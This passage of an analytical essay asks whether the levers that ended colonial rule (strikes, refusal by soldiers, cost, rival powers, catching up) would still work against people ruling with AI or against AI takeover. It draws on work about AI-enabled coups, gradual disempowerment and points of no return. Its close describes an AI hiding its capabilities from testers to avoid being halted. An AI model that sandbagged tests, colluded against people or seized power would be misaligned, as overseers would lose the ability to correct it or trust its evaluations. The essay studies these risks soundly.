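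| | Niger in 1960 | Niger in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sovereignty | 2: independent in August, in the UN by September | 2: unchanged |
| Control of force | 0: French troops stayed, and French officers led much of the new army | 1: the French have gone, but the government uses Russian instructors and has lost control of some rural areas to jihadists |
| Money and resources | 0: CFA franc, and soon a French first claim on uranium | 1: the state announced in 2025 that it was nationalizing the main uranium mine, but it still uses the CFA franc |
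| Ability to leave | 0: French officials had helped defeat the campaign for a "no" vote in 1958 | 1: it has left its defense ties with France and ECOWAS, but not the currency |

Legal sovereignty was the same in both years, so it doesn't show what changed in between. The change was also uneven. In 1974, Niger's army overthrew President Hamani Diori while he was pressing France for more uranium revenue. His successor sent the French garrison away, but a later government invited French troops back to fight jihadists.

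The marks measure the state's power against outsiders, not the power of Nigeriens over their state. The general who expelled the French had overthrown an elected president in July 2023. Niger's neighbors responded by having the regional central bank cut off Niger's government, which then missed debt payments. France had given up its regular seats on the bank's governing bodies by then, so the governments using the bank against Niger were mostly African.

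## What the cases share, where they differ, and which explanation fits best

Niger became independent in 1960 without a war, but the Viet Minh needed heavy artillery to end French rule, and black South Africans needed two more decades of strikes and protests to end white-minority rule. The table below compares what ended colonial or white-minority rule in twelve cases. "Decisive" means that without this factor, rule would probably have lasted several years longer or ended on very different terms. "Contributing" means that the factor made staying harder or leaving easier, and "absent" means there is little sign that it mattered. These are rough judgments, and historians would dispute many of them.

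"Armed servants" covers soldiers and police who stopped obeying or whom the ruler no longer trusted, including men from the ruling country. "Catching up" means gaining the rulers' education, organization or weapons. For Rhodesia and South Africa, the opinion column refers to the opinion of white citizens.

| Case | Labor and taxes | Armed servants | Cost | Opinion in the metropole | Outside powers | Catching up |
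|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1947 | Contributing | Decisive | Contributing | Contributing | Contributing | Contributing |
| Indonesia, 1949 | Absent | Absent | Contributing | Absent | Decisive | Decisive |
| Vietnam, 1954 | Absent | Absent | Contributing | Contributing | Decisive | Decisive |
| Gold Coast, 1957 | Contributing | Absent | Contributing | Absent | Absent | Decisive |
| Malaya, 1957 | Absent | Absent | Contributing | Absent | Absent | Contributing |
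| Belgian Congo, 1960 | Contributing | Absent | Contributing | Decisive | Contributing | Absent |
| French West Africa, 1960 | Contributing | Absent | Decisive | Contributing | Contributing | Contributing |
| Algeria, 1962 | Absent | Contributing | Contributing | Decisive | Contributing | Contributing |
| Kenya, 1963 | Absent | Absent | Decisive | Contributing | Contributing | Contributing |
| Portuguese Africa, 1974–75 | Absent | Decisive | Contributing | Contributing | Contributing | Contributing |
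| Rhodesia, 1980 | Absent | Absent | Contributing | Contributing | Decisive | Contributing |
| South Africa, 1994 | Decisive | Absent | Contributing | Contributing | Contributing | Contributing |

No lever was decisive in more than three cases. None was decisive in Malaya, because Britain offered independence partly to win the war there. Cost appears in every row, but the cost column partly repeats the others, because strikes, boycotts and ambushes all make a colony more expensive to rule.

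In every case, the ruled greatly outnumbered the rulers' own people in the territory, and whoever made the final decision could accept the result. British officials could go home, the Dutch expected to keep their investments, and white South Africans kept their property. The settlers in Algeria had much more to lose and resisted much harder, but the French government made the decision.

### Three rival explanations

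In *The End of the British Empire*, the historian John Darwin considers three explanations of Britain's retreat: that Britain had become too weak in a world of superpowers, that colonial nationalism had become overwhelming, and that the British had decided they no longer needed an empire. Historians of the other empires choose among much the same explanations.

The timing of the withdrawals is one reason to credit the nationalists. In the 1950s British, French and Belgian officials were still planning for decades of further rule, but something made them leave much sooner. Nationalists could also weaken an empire even when their campaigns failed. Hack reviews the work of Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher. Robinson argued that empires largely consisted of bargains with local elites. Gallagher found that the more the government of India taxed and interfered, the more reason Indians had to organize,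 and the more the government had to offer in return for their cooperation. This helps explain how Congress could come out of failed campaigns with more power.

But many accounts go further and treat nationalism as an inevitable product of colonial rule. De Gaulle took this view in his memoirs, suggesting that France had created the desire for self-rule by bringing its colonies French ideas of nationhood. Lawrence (2013), in *Imperial Rule and the Politics of Nationalism*, thinks this is hindsight. In November 1942, French administrators in Morocco reported that Moroccans' attachment to France was "deeper and more sincere than ever." Little more than a year later, Moroccans founded an independence party and held mass demonstrations. The administrators may have been badly informed, as rulers often are. But the demands for equality within the French empire also suggest that independence was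 not the only possible goal.

The second explanation, that the metropole chose to leave, relies on the fact that most of the departing armies were undefeated. Britain could have stayed in Kenya, and France could have stayed in Algeria. *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization* (1994), by the sociologist David Strang, offers a reason they might not have wanted to. Strang argues that a metropole whose own people are equal citizens won't extend full membership to the colonized, but finds it distasteful to crush movements that ask for what its own citizens already have. He thinks the growing gap in political and social rights caused most of the tension, and that differences in legal status mattered less.

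Portugal fits this argument, since it was a dictatorship and held on to its colonies longest. But governments sometimes chose to leave under pressure. Iain Macleod, for example, chose to give up Kenya because he feared another rebellion.

The third explanation is that the international order no longer allowed empire. The best evidence for it is that so many different colonies became independent at about the same time. Strang (1991), in *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, reasoned that if internal development led colonies to independence, older colonies should have been more likely to become independent than newer ones. He found that the rate of decolonization varied greatly between periods but hardly at all with a colony's age. He concluded that the main causes were outside the colonies: the presence of a dominant world power, the rise of anticolonial ideas, and the example of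 colonies that had already become independent.

This test is clever, but a colony's age is a crude measure of the social and political changes inside it. The Gold Coast and Nigeria could have acquired newspapers, unions and parties in the same few decades even if Britain had ruled one much longer than the other.

### Darwin's combination and Tesser's objection

Darwin doesn't choose among the three explanations. As Hack summarizes his argument, domestic, colonial and international pressures interlocked, and the Second World War brought them together. Britain's defeats between 1939 and 1942 did four kinds of lasting damage:

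- They ended its unusually close relationship with the white-ruled dominions, such as Australia.
- They led to the loss of India, which had supplied much of Britain's power in Asia.
- They turned the world's great creditor into a debtor.
- They brought the United States, the Soviet Union and Nationalist China onto the world stage as major actors.

Britain survived the war partly by promising India self-government and demanding more from its other colonies, and both measures later weakened its control over them. Two waves of independence followed, in Asia from 1945 to 1948 and in Africa from 1960 to 1964.

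This explains why such different pressures arrived together. Portugal, which stayed neutral in the war, also kept its empire longest, though its dictatorship may be the better explanation. The long delay in Africa is harder to explain. Hack points out that Britain had large ambitions after 1945. It planned new federations and even turned Sarawak and North Borneo into colonies in 1946, so its leaders evidently did not think the war had fatally weakened the empire.

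Hack also thinks this tradition of history gives colonized people too small a role. Darwin treats the rising demands of local elites more as a result of British weakness than as a cause of it. His main interest is the end of Britain's system of world power, which he thinks had almost disappeared by the end of 1968. From that point of view, even India's independence can look like an adjustment to that system.

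Tesser argues that empires remained viable even after major wars, contrary to the assumption that they were already dying. In *Rethinking the End of the Empire and the Birth of the Nation* (Lima, 2025), an interview about her book, she says that most of the empires that broke up after the First World War would have survived if Germany and its allies had won. The interviewer takes her to mean that empires in general stayed viable until the Second World War.

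Tesser gives the British-led reconquest in Asia after 1945 much of the blame for turning other demands into demands for separation. Africa lay largely outside the theater of war, and its politics were less violent and less separatist. Her theory is that so many activists ended up talking about nations because the great powers decided which states to recognize. Most of those powers thought of themselves as nations, so a movement that wanted recognition had good reason to describe itself as one too.

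Tesser is convincing about how open the outcome was, especially in French Africa, but less so about India, where Congress had demanded complete independence in 1930. Whether an empire was "viable" is also hard to test, because one that lasted until a world war hit it may have been either sound or fragile and lucky.

### What the statistical studies found

Strang's studies use event-history analysis, which tracks each territory year by year until it becomes independent, to estimate what made independence more likely in a given year.

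In *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001* (2010), the sociologists Andreas Wimmer and Yuval Feinstein applied it to 145 of today's countries. They wanted to explain the creation of nation-states, meaning independent states that claim in their constitutions to rule in the name of a nation of equal citizens. This includes decolonization, but also the creation of nation-states in countries like Japan that were never colonies. By 2001, 139 of the 145 had become nation-states.

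The study tested several well-known theories. Nobody had measured industrialization or how directly a territory was ruled, so it used miles of railway and government spending as rough substitutes. Neither industrialization nor literacy reliably made a nation-state more likely. Latin America became independent before it industrialized, and Africa became independent with little industry, while the industrialized Soviet republics did not become independent until 1991. More direct rule seemed to make a nation-state less likely, but this result depended mostly on a few Middle Eastern monarchies.

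Wars, nationalist organizations and nearby examples did make a difference. The percentages below follow from the coefficients in the study's main model:

| Change | Effect on the yearly odds of becoming a nation-state |
|---|---|
| A national organization exists | About three times as high |
| One more new nation-state in the neighborhood in the past five years | 67% higher |
| One more war in the territory in the past year | 62% higher |
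| One more war elsewhere in the empire in the past year | 35% higher |
| One more new nation-state in the same empire in the past five years | 13% higher |

These changes are large in relative terms, but the average yearly chance was only around 1 percent. Dependent territories were also less likely to break away from a center with a large share of the world's economic and military power. Wimmer and Feinstein conclude that nation-states appear when the balance of power shifts toward nationalists, whether or not society has modernized.

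Wimmer and Feinstein find no support for the idea that global norms caused the change, which contradicts Strang. He found in one study that colonies became independent faster after the UN's anticolonial declaration of 1960, and in another that each colony's independence made others around the world more likely to follow. Wimmer and Feinstein report that the second result disappears if they exclude the years after 1955, when Africa became independent. They also find that democracies were no more likely than other rulers to lose their dependencies, which counts against Strang's argument about citizenship. But they agree with him that independence spread within empires and that powerful metropoles were better at holding on to their dependencies.

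Wimmer and Feinstein's own test of global norms is weak, however, because the number of nation-states in the world rose so steadily that the model could not separate its effect from the effect of time. The model also shows a sharp rise in the underlying chance of independence after the Second World War. Wimmer and Feinstein admit that this could reflect American power, the UN, a growing world economy or the declining popularity of empire in Britain and France, so the model leaves much of the postwar wave unexplained. They also note that Britain and France had the power to resist in sub-Saharan Africa around 1960 but mostly did not try. Their theory does not account for rulers who are unwilling to use their power.

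Lawrence asked more narrowly when people in the French empire began to demonstrate for independence. Nine of the eleven colonies that foreign forces occupied during the Second World War had nationalist outbreaks, while none of the twenty-one that stayed under French control did, according to MacDonald's review in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues. Lawrence also recorded nationalist incidents in Morocco month by month from 1934 to 1956. Incidents were more common when French authority had been disrupted, and at those times people preferred large demonstrations to strikes or meetings. In quieter periods, people often used religious or secular holidays as cover.

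The difference between nine out of eleven and none out of twenty-one is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the occupied colonies may have differed from the rest in other ways. The pattern fits Britain's empire less well. India had mass protests even though it stayed under British control throughout the war, and Britain calmed nationalist demands in Malaya, which had been occupied. Lawrence says that nationalist movements were not the only cause of decolonization, or even the main one, so her results can't explain why France left.

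### Why it is hard to say which cause was necessary

A historian who sees that a government faced three pressures and then left a colony can't tell from that alone whether each pressure was necessary. Suppose the government will leave once the total pressure reaches 10. If each pressure was 4, the total was 12, but if any one had been missing it would have been 8 and the government would have stayed, so all three were necessary. If each pressure was 6, the total was 18, and the government would have left even without one of them, so no single pressure was necessary.

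Real pressures are even harder to separate because they affect one another. In Indonesia, for example, the guerrillas and American pressure each made the other more effective, so it makes little sense to assign each a share of the result.

Every lever in the table except cost is absent from at least one case, so none of the other five was necessary everywhere. But comparing the twelve cases helps only somewhat, because what happened in one could affect others. The Congo, for example, became independent without catching up, but only after Belgium had seen other empires retreat.

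A combination of causes close to Darwin's probably fits the evidence best, as long as it gives colonial movements more weight than he does. The war and its aftermath explain why several different empires fell within thirty years, but not why Britain left East Africa in the early 1960s when its officials had been considering the 1970s. Explaining that timing requires the movements in the colonies and the example of neighbouring countries. The colonial powers' choices explain much of how violent the end was and who took over.

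### Peoples whom the rulers did not need

Even twelve cases can mislead if all of them ended the same way. Wimmer and Feinstein chose their 145 territories from the map of 2001, so Tibet, Kurdistan and Western Sahara are missing. They think this matters little because most new states come out of empires, and they believe no empires are left. But leaving these places out makes it look as though dominated peoples recover power more often than they do.

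The larger gap concerns peoples who became minorities in their own land. In a dataset of this kind, Australia counts as a country that became a nation-state, but that result doesn't show what happened to Aboriginal Australians. Hack also warns that studying decolonization as the decline of a world power can push aside the experience of first nations.

In most overseas colonies, rulers needed local people. *Imperialism, Colonialism, and Decolonization*, an encyclopedia article, notes that even France and Portugal, which officially aimed at assimilation, relied heavily on indigenous authorities. Where settlers wanted land more than labor, as in most of Australia and North America, they had less reason to let the inhabitants stay, and the conquered seldom regained control. Some have since won back land or some local self-government, but the settlers' descendants still dominate the states they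 live in.

Settlers also took land in Algeria, Kenya, Rhodesia and South Africa, but they remained minorities and employed African workers. All four countries came under majority rule. It is hard to say how much of this difference came from the settlers' need for labor and how much from numbers alone, since a large majority can fight, vote or wait in ways that a small minority cannot.

### Which levers required dependence

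| Lever | Did the ruler have to depend on the ruled? | What else it required |
|---|---|---|
| Labor and taxes | Yes | Workers or taxpayers whom the ruler could not easily replace |
| Armed servants | Yes, if they came from the colony | Soldiers or police who were able to refuse |
| Cost | For lost income, but not for the cost of fighting | A ruler unwilling to pay any price |
| Opinion in the metropole | No | Citizens whose votes, taxes or service the government needed |
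| Outside powers | No | A state willing to act, with enough force or something the ruler needed |
| Catching up | No, though dependence often made it easier | Access to skills and weapons, and enough time |

Of the thirteen "decisive" marks in the first table, only three clearly come from the ruler's need for the ruled: the soldiers in India, the workers in South Africa, and the cost of treating workers equally in French West Africa. The Gold Coast might be a fourth, because Britain needed a popular party to make its constitution work. By this count, rulers more often left for reasons other than what their subjects could withhold. The judgments behind the count are rough, but many of them would have to change to reverse the result.

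Most of the other means of ending colonial rule also depended on someone the ruler needed. The Netherlands needed American aid, Rhodesia needed South African railways, and Portugal needed its own army captains. Force was the main exception. The Viet Minh could shell Dien Bien Phu without supplying anything the French wanted, and American forces destroyed Japan's empire without help from Korean workers.

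Colonial governments' dependence on local people also mattered long before independence. Governments trained the clerks and soldiers they needed, and they had a reason not to drive out or replace their workers. This was weak protection, as the huge number of deaths under forced labor in the Congo around 1900 shows. But where it held, a large population remained to organize parties, attract allies and take over the state when the rulers weakened.

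## Whether the same levers would work against AI that needs no human labor

Colonial governments needed many of the people they ruled, but a ruler whose workers, clerks and soldiers were all machines would not.

That ruler could be a president or the head of a company who uses obedient AI to govern everyone else. Such a person would still have relatives and human rivals, and would need to keep the AI obedient. Or AI systems might rule in pursuit of goals that no person had chosen for them. Bales uses the term "AI takeover" only for this case. Some levers might work against a human ruler with an AI army but not against AI itself.

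### Do states serve people because they need them?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well mainly because these systems needed people to function. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting, and also without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Pay for labor has made up about 60 percent of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI did the work, most people would lose their main income, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

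Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that governments became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, seem to be less responsive because they rely less on their citizens. They can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax have less influence over the government. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might treat its citizens the same way.

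Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the "intelligence curse," after the resource curse that often afflicts countries rich in oil or minerals. They argue that powerful people will have much less incentive to invest in others once they can earn their income from AI instead of other people's work.

Oil states are only partial evidence for this. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government with another source of income doesn't always stop serving its citizens. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so we can't learn from them what would happen if a state needed neither. Britain relied on Indian taxes and soldiers for generations while giving most Indians no vote, so being needed doesn't guarantee people a say.

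Governments could keep people comfortable by sharing the wealth AI produced, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens living on state payments would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say in decisions. Their example is the many Indigenous cultures of North America, which in some ways are livelier than ever but have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people could not even afford necessities, because AI systems would outbid them for land and energy.

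Either outcome could happen without anyone planning it. A company or an army that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to a competitor that doesn't, so each has a reason to hand a little more control to AI.

### Coups without soldiers, and South Korea in 2024

A coup could bring about the same loss of influence much faster. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and that advanced AI could replace all of them. They mean AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, and that can control robots able to replace human soldiers. A leader might openly make such systems obey him, or the head of an AI company might secretly make them loyal to himself.

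Coups often depend on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do, as British rule in India did. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains that a small part of an army can succeed by convincing the rest that everyone else has already accepted the new rulers. But the new rulers then need the rest of society to cooperate. He mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread. He suggests that powerful AI could replace people who stop cooperating.

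South Korea nearly lost its democracy this way, but with human troops. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, which his opponents controlled. His military command suspended political activity and allowed arrests without warrants. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026), enough lawmakers got through a blockade to vote unanimously against the decree, which ended after about six hours.

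Some soldiers helped by being slow. The Korea Times (2024) reported that those sent to take servers from the election commission went to a nearby convenience store and ate instant noodles. One lawmaker said the servers stayed where they were because the men had in effect refused their orders. *Testing Democratic Resilience*, an article on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, says that soldiers and police obeyed half-heartedly and that some actively resisted. It contrasts this with 1952, when the president ignored a similar vote by the Assembly.

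Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* credits "various commanders" who refused orders during South Korea's martial law crisis with probably preventing something worse. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) gives more of the credit to lower-ranking soldiers. Other commanders obeyed. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five of them to between 9 and 18 years in prison for sending troops and organizing teams to arrest politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

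The soldiers' refusal was therefore only partial, and the lawmakers and the crowds outside also mattered. Yoon claimed at his trial that he had always been prepared to respect the vote, but the court did not believe him and sentenced him to life in prison. Still, the lawmakers needed only a few hours to vote, and the soldiers' reluctance helped give them that time. Machines that obeyed the president at once might have left them too little.

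### What each lever would require

The table lists what would have to be true for each colonial lever to survive.

| Lever | Against people who rule with AI | Against AI that rules |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | The rulers' machines still need people to build, power or repair them | AI still needs human work that machines can't do more cheaply |
| Refusal by armed servants | AI refuses unlawful orders, even from those who control it | Some AI systems refuse to act against people |
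| Cost of control | Watching and policing people remains expensive | Subduing people costs AI more than dealing with them peacefully |
| Sympathy among the rulers | Someone with influence over the ruler cares about everyone else | AI's goals include human welfare |
| Rival powers | Another state has comparable AI and is willing to help | Another strong AI gains from an alliance with people, or cares about them |
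| Catching up | Outsiders can get similar AI and the chips to run it | People control other AI that improves at least as fast |

### Strikes and the work AI still needs

In late 2026 AI still depends on a lot of human work, so some strikes would disrupt it. People build the data centers, make the chips, run the power grid and repair nearly all of this equipment. AI systems now do much of the programming at the companies that develop them, but those companies still pay human researchers very well.

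Forethought thinks this gives the researchers considerable bargaining power. It suggests that they jointly pledge not to work on certain uses of AI. Its model is the Federation of American Scientists, which people who had worked on the atomic bomb founded in 1945 and which supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control. Forethought had a reason to sound hopeful, because it was trying to recruit people for projects like this, but the salaries are evidence that employers can't easily do without these researchers.

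Different kinds of workers would probably lose their bargaining power at different times. AI research happens largely on computers, so AI could take it over while people were still laying cables and installing cooling pipes. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 with mass production. But robots can't yet do every physical task as well as people can, and Forethought expects that they will need significant technical progress to get there.

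Rising wages would not show that workers were safe. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. For a time, the remaining workers could disrupt a great deal of production by striking, much as the railwaymen of French West Africa could. But there would be fewer of them each year, and a strike would give their employers another reason to automate their jobs.

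Strikes would work against AI only if people still had something to sell. They might, because AI could become very powerful while people were still better at some jobs. Some people expect AI to treat us as we treat ants, with which nobody trades. Ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning the inside of pipes or protecting crops from other insects, and a million of them would cost only a few dollars a day to feed. We don't hire them mainly because we can't tell them what we want or make an agreement with them. AI wouldn't have this problem with people, because it can talk to us.

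Even if machines could do every job more cheaply than people, hiring a person might free a machine for more valuable work, so weak creatures are not necessarily useless to strong ones. But the pay could be too low to live on. If a machine could do an hour's work for ten cents, nobody would have to pay a person more than that for the same work, and a strike would cost the ruler almost nothing.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

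Developers could train military AI to refuse a commander's unlawful orders, as soldiers are supposed to do. Forethought recommends this, and also proposes requiring several officials to approve large operations. It wants armies to buy from several suppliers so that no one company could control the whole force through hidden loyalties in its AI. More tentatively, it suggests never using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens.

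Machines might even be better than soldiers at refusing a coup leader's orders. Thousands of copies of one system would probably respond to an order in much the same way, so if the system reliably refused, the leader could not start with a small group of willing troops. But if one copy wrongly obeyed, the rest might too, and someone who found a way to hack one copy might be able to hack them all.

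South Korea shows how hard it would be to decide which orders the machines should refuse. Yoon was the lawful president, and South Korean presidents can declare martial law in an emergency. The Constitutional Court did not remove him from office until April 2025. A machine would have had to judge his orders within minutes, perhaps after hearing only his side. Forethought warns that leaders could also use AI to write legal justifications that would persuade military AI to cooperate. A ban on domestic use would require less legal judgment, though a government facing an armed revolt would want an exception.

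A coup might also succeed even if most of the machines stayed out of it. Davidson thinks it could work if 10 percent of them were secretly loyal to its leader and the other 90 percent did nothing during the confusion. Passive soldiers hindered the president in Seoul because he needed them to act, but a leader with enough loyal machines would only need the others not to interfere.

These safeguards would have to be in place before a leader wanted to break them. According to Forethought, US policy on autonomous weapons rests on a Defense Department directive that officials could withdraw at any time, and no specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military. The US military has reportedly already used Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, Claude, in the raid on Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and to help choose targets in Iran.

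If AI itself had seized power, training other systems to refuse would help only if those systems were strong enough for their refusal to matter.

### Whether control would still be expensive

Empires left some colonies because occupying them cost more than it was worth. France sent 400,000 soldiers to Algeria. Running that many robots around the clock would cost about $63 billion a year at $18 an hour, or $3.5 billion at $1 an hour, using estimates that Forethought cites. These figures leave out weapons and bases and assume that robots can do a soldier's job, so they show only how much cheaper an occupation might become. Robots also have no families at home to turn against a war, and AI could watch a population without thousands of police informers.

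Some people think AI would prefer to trade with humans and obey the law even if it could seize power. War destroys things that both sides could have used, and the attacker may lose. An AI that wanted resources might therefore do better by getting rich within the existing system of property and contracts. On this view, people's weakness partly protects them, since AI would gain little from defeating anyone who posed no threat. AI systems would also want reliable rules for dealing with one another, and these would probably grow out of existing human laws. People might then keep their savings and legal rights even after losing most of their influence.

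Bales similarly argues that an AI that attacked people would risk retaliation from people using whatever AI they still controlled. Trade could give it the benefits of human work at less risk. But he adds that even peaceful trade can give the stronger party power over the weaker one.

This argument is strongest while the two sides are fairly close in power. If an AI could win quickly, the damage from a war might be tiny compared with what it could gain over the following centuries. It might also expect people to improve their control over AI, which would be a reason to act while it still could. Laws protect property only if somebody strong enough is willing to enforce them. Settlers in North America broke many of their treaties with Indigenous nations once they had the numbers and weapons to take the land.

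### Sympathy among the rulers

French opinion about Algeria mattered because the government needed votes and conscripts. A leader who ruled with AI might need neither. Some of his allies might still object to cruelty, but Forethought notes that he could eventually replace even his closest allies with AI. How everyone else was treated would then depend largely on what he was willing to do.

An AI ruler would be sympathetic only if its goals included human welfare, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Bales mentions several ways it might still happen. Developers might have enough control over an AI's goals to ensure minimal respect for people, or training might leave it with firm rules against harming them. A system clever enough to seize power might also be able to reflect on what it ought to do. He doesn't judge how likely these are.

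Sympathy would lose less force than the other levers if AI stopped needing people, and a small amount might be enough. Britain had so little reason to keep most of its remaining Pacific islands that it gave them up partly to avoid embarrassment. Bales describes a future in which AI uses most of the galaxy's resources but leaves people enough to run a flourishing civilization on Earth. People could still govern themselves, though they would have no say in most of what happened in the galaxy.

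### Rival AI systems as outside powers

Guerrillas in Indonesia and Vietnam won with help from foreign governments that had their own reasons to oppose the colonial rulers. If several AI systems compete for power, Bales thinks people might be able to ally with some against others. A single person, company or country rarely holds more than 80 percent of the wealth or power. If AI follows the same pattern, no single system will be able to ignore all the others.

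But the number of serious competitors could shrink. Forethought expects the cost of building the best AI to drive out smaller companies, and governments might merge the rest into a single project for security reasons. The first project whose AI can do AI research might also pull far ahead. AI systems could also cooperate against people. It is unclear how easily they could do this, since two copies of the same system may not have the same goals, and even allies with similar goals often struggle to coordinate.

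Rivals must also have a reason to help. Japan expelled the Europeans from Southeast Asia to rule it, and a rival AI that won might likewise keep what it had taken. China armed the Viet Minh partly because a friendly Vietnam would protect its border. Unless the rival AI already cared about people, they would need something comparable to offer it, such as control of power plants or chip factories.

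Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand more decisions to AI because they fear falling behind other countries. Competition among many powers would make it harder for one ruler to control everyone, but it would also put more pressure on each power to replace its own soldiers and officials with AI.

### Catching up with a ruler that keeps improving

The Viet Minh could catch up because a howitzer works for whoever captures it, and because the French built much the same kind of camp twice. AI models are computer files, so they are even easier to copy than howitzers. But running millions of copies takes enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders would find much harder to get.

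The speed of improvement matters even more. Suppose one group has AI six months ahead of everyone else's. If AI doubles in strength every four months, the group's systems are nearly three times as strong as the others. If AI begins to improve itself and doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as strong. People who stayed six months behind would have better AI every year but would be no closer to winning.

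Forethought therefore wants companies to share their strongest general-purpose systems widely, or at least with auditors, legislators and many of their own employees. It would restrict systems that are dangerous in other ways, such as those that design weapons. Sharing might prevent one person from getting far ahead of everyone else, but it would help less against AI takeover if the systems people relied on had goals of their own.

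### How much power radical disempowerment would take

Bales thinks the most extreme outcomes require extremely powerful AI with very ambitious goals. But an AI strong enough to rule people might have little to gain from their work and little to fear from them, and so no reason to give them orders. On this argument, AI has a motive to dominate people only in what he calls a "Goldilocks zone," where it can overpower them but still wants their labor or fears their resistance. AI might pass through this zone as it improves, or the zone might not exist.

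AI that needs no human labor would have less reason to rule people than the colonial powers did, but it would also have less reason to keep them alive. Bales accepts that people could still lose what they need to live if an AI wanted more and more land, energy and materials. The AI could take these things without commanding anyone, and people could not stop it by refusing to work. Settlers in Australia wanted land far more than they wanted Aboriginal labor, and this did not protect Aboriginal people.

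Whether AI would behave like this depends on its goals. A system that had to finish one limited task would need few resources and have little reason to control civilization. The danger comes mainly from goals that cover long periods and always reward having more, although many systems with modest goals might together crowd people out. In 2024 Bales judged the arguments that AI would develop boundless goals to be speculative. AI has become far more capable since then, but that alone does not show that it has such goals.

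## When a loss of power becomes irreversible

The levers that ended colonial rule would probably weaken gradually as AI took over more work, so people might have to use them years before anyone seized power. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the date to worry about is the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it significantly. That day could come long before AI systems control a government.

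He gives three examples. In the first, a company keeps a superhuman AI contained, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and competitors will soon release their own. In the second, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and are so profitable that political opposition to slowing down is too strong to overcome. In the third, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments to take the danger seriously. In any of these cases, AI might need years to take control, but people could no longer stop it.

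Kokotajlo asked when it becomes too late to prevent a takeover. For people who have already lost power, the point of no return is the time after which no action still available to a given group can restore its influence. The two dates can be far apart. By the mid-nineteenth century, Indians could no longer keep the British out, but they could still force them to leave.

### Whose options, and which ones

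Critics have objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible actions. If someone plans to catch a falling ball in a net that breaks above a certain speed, there is a last moment when the plan can work. A stronger net would make that moment later, so it depends on the net as well as the ball. Kokotajlo partly allows for this, because his definition refers to a particular group and what it can do. He also accepts that influence might fade over several years and may already be fading.

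Whether Britain had passed a point of no return in India by December 1946 depends on whether we count actions it could have taken but did not want to take. By then the Cabinet no longer believed that it could restore firm British rule. The Cabinet was probably right, given the forces Britain had and the sacrifices it would accept. With many more troops and a willingness to stay for another twenty years, Britain might have held on for a while.

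Gabriel Alfour, who writes about the geopolitics of AI, distinguishes a hard point of no return from a soft one. After the hard one, AI systems can prevent people from turning them off. After the soft one, people could still turn them off but no longer want to, perhaps because their economies or armies rely on them. He thinks the soft one will probably come first and be about as difficult to recover from as the hard one.

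But political will can return. Mass unemployment, for example, might bring a party that opposes AI to power. Alfour replies that he means governments so captive that they have no independent will left, which is worse than a lack of interest in regulation.

The colonial record gives some support both to the view that a lack of political will is temporary and to the view that it can last. The US Congress tolerated apartheid for decades before it imposed serious sanctions in 1986, so a lack of will in one year is weak evidence about the next. But Europe's will to hold colonies faded and has not come back. Losing the will to reverse AI domination should probably count as a point of no return only if something would keep that will from returning. This might be true if voters could no longer find out what AI systems were doing, or if switching the systems off would leave cities without food.

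### Mistaking the temporary for the permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of influence as permanent only if no realistic means of restoring it remains. They add that a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims it is impossible must explain why every realistic route would stay closed.

France had been in Algeria for 124 years when the revolt began in 1954. Despite its length, French rule could still be reversed because Muslims greatly outnumbered settlers and had organized parties and unions. In Australia, Aboriginal people could not recover control because they had become a small minority whom the settlers did not need.

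Colonial officials mistakenly believed that their rule could not be reversed, an error that *Decolonization as Moment and Process* describes as an "illusion of permanence." They could see that their rule was stable, but paid too little attention to what kept it stable.

People living under AI rule might make the same mistake and stop looking for ways to resist. People are in charge today, and they could make a version of this mistake too. Belgian officials thought thirty years was a scandalously short time to give up the Congo, and they had less than five. Governments that expect to have decades to adapt to AI could be just as wrong.

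People may also mistake an irreversible loss for a reversible one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control may go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. The losses could be uneven, just as Niger's recovery differed across the four marks of independence. For example, a country might still hold elections after losing the ability to change the systems that run its economy.

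An AI could also have a reason to hide how capable it had become. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, considers a case in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If hiding its abilities is easy and people are unlikely to catch it, a capable AI that wants to continue will hide them, even if its goals are good. Tests would then fail when people needed them to decide whether to halt the AI. Researchers have made language models deliberately underperform on such tests, though this doesn't show that the models would do so in the situation Mohseni describes.

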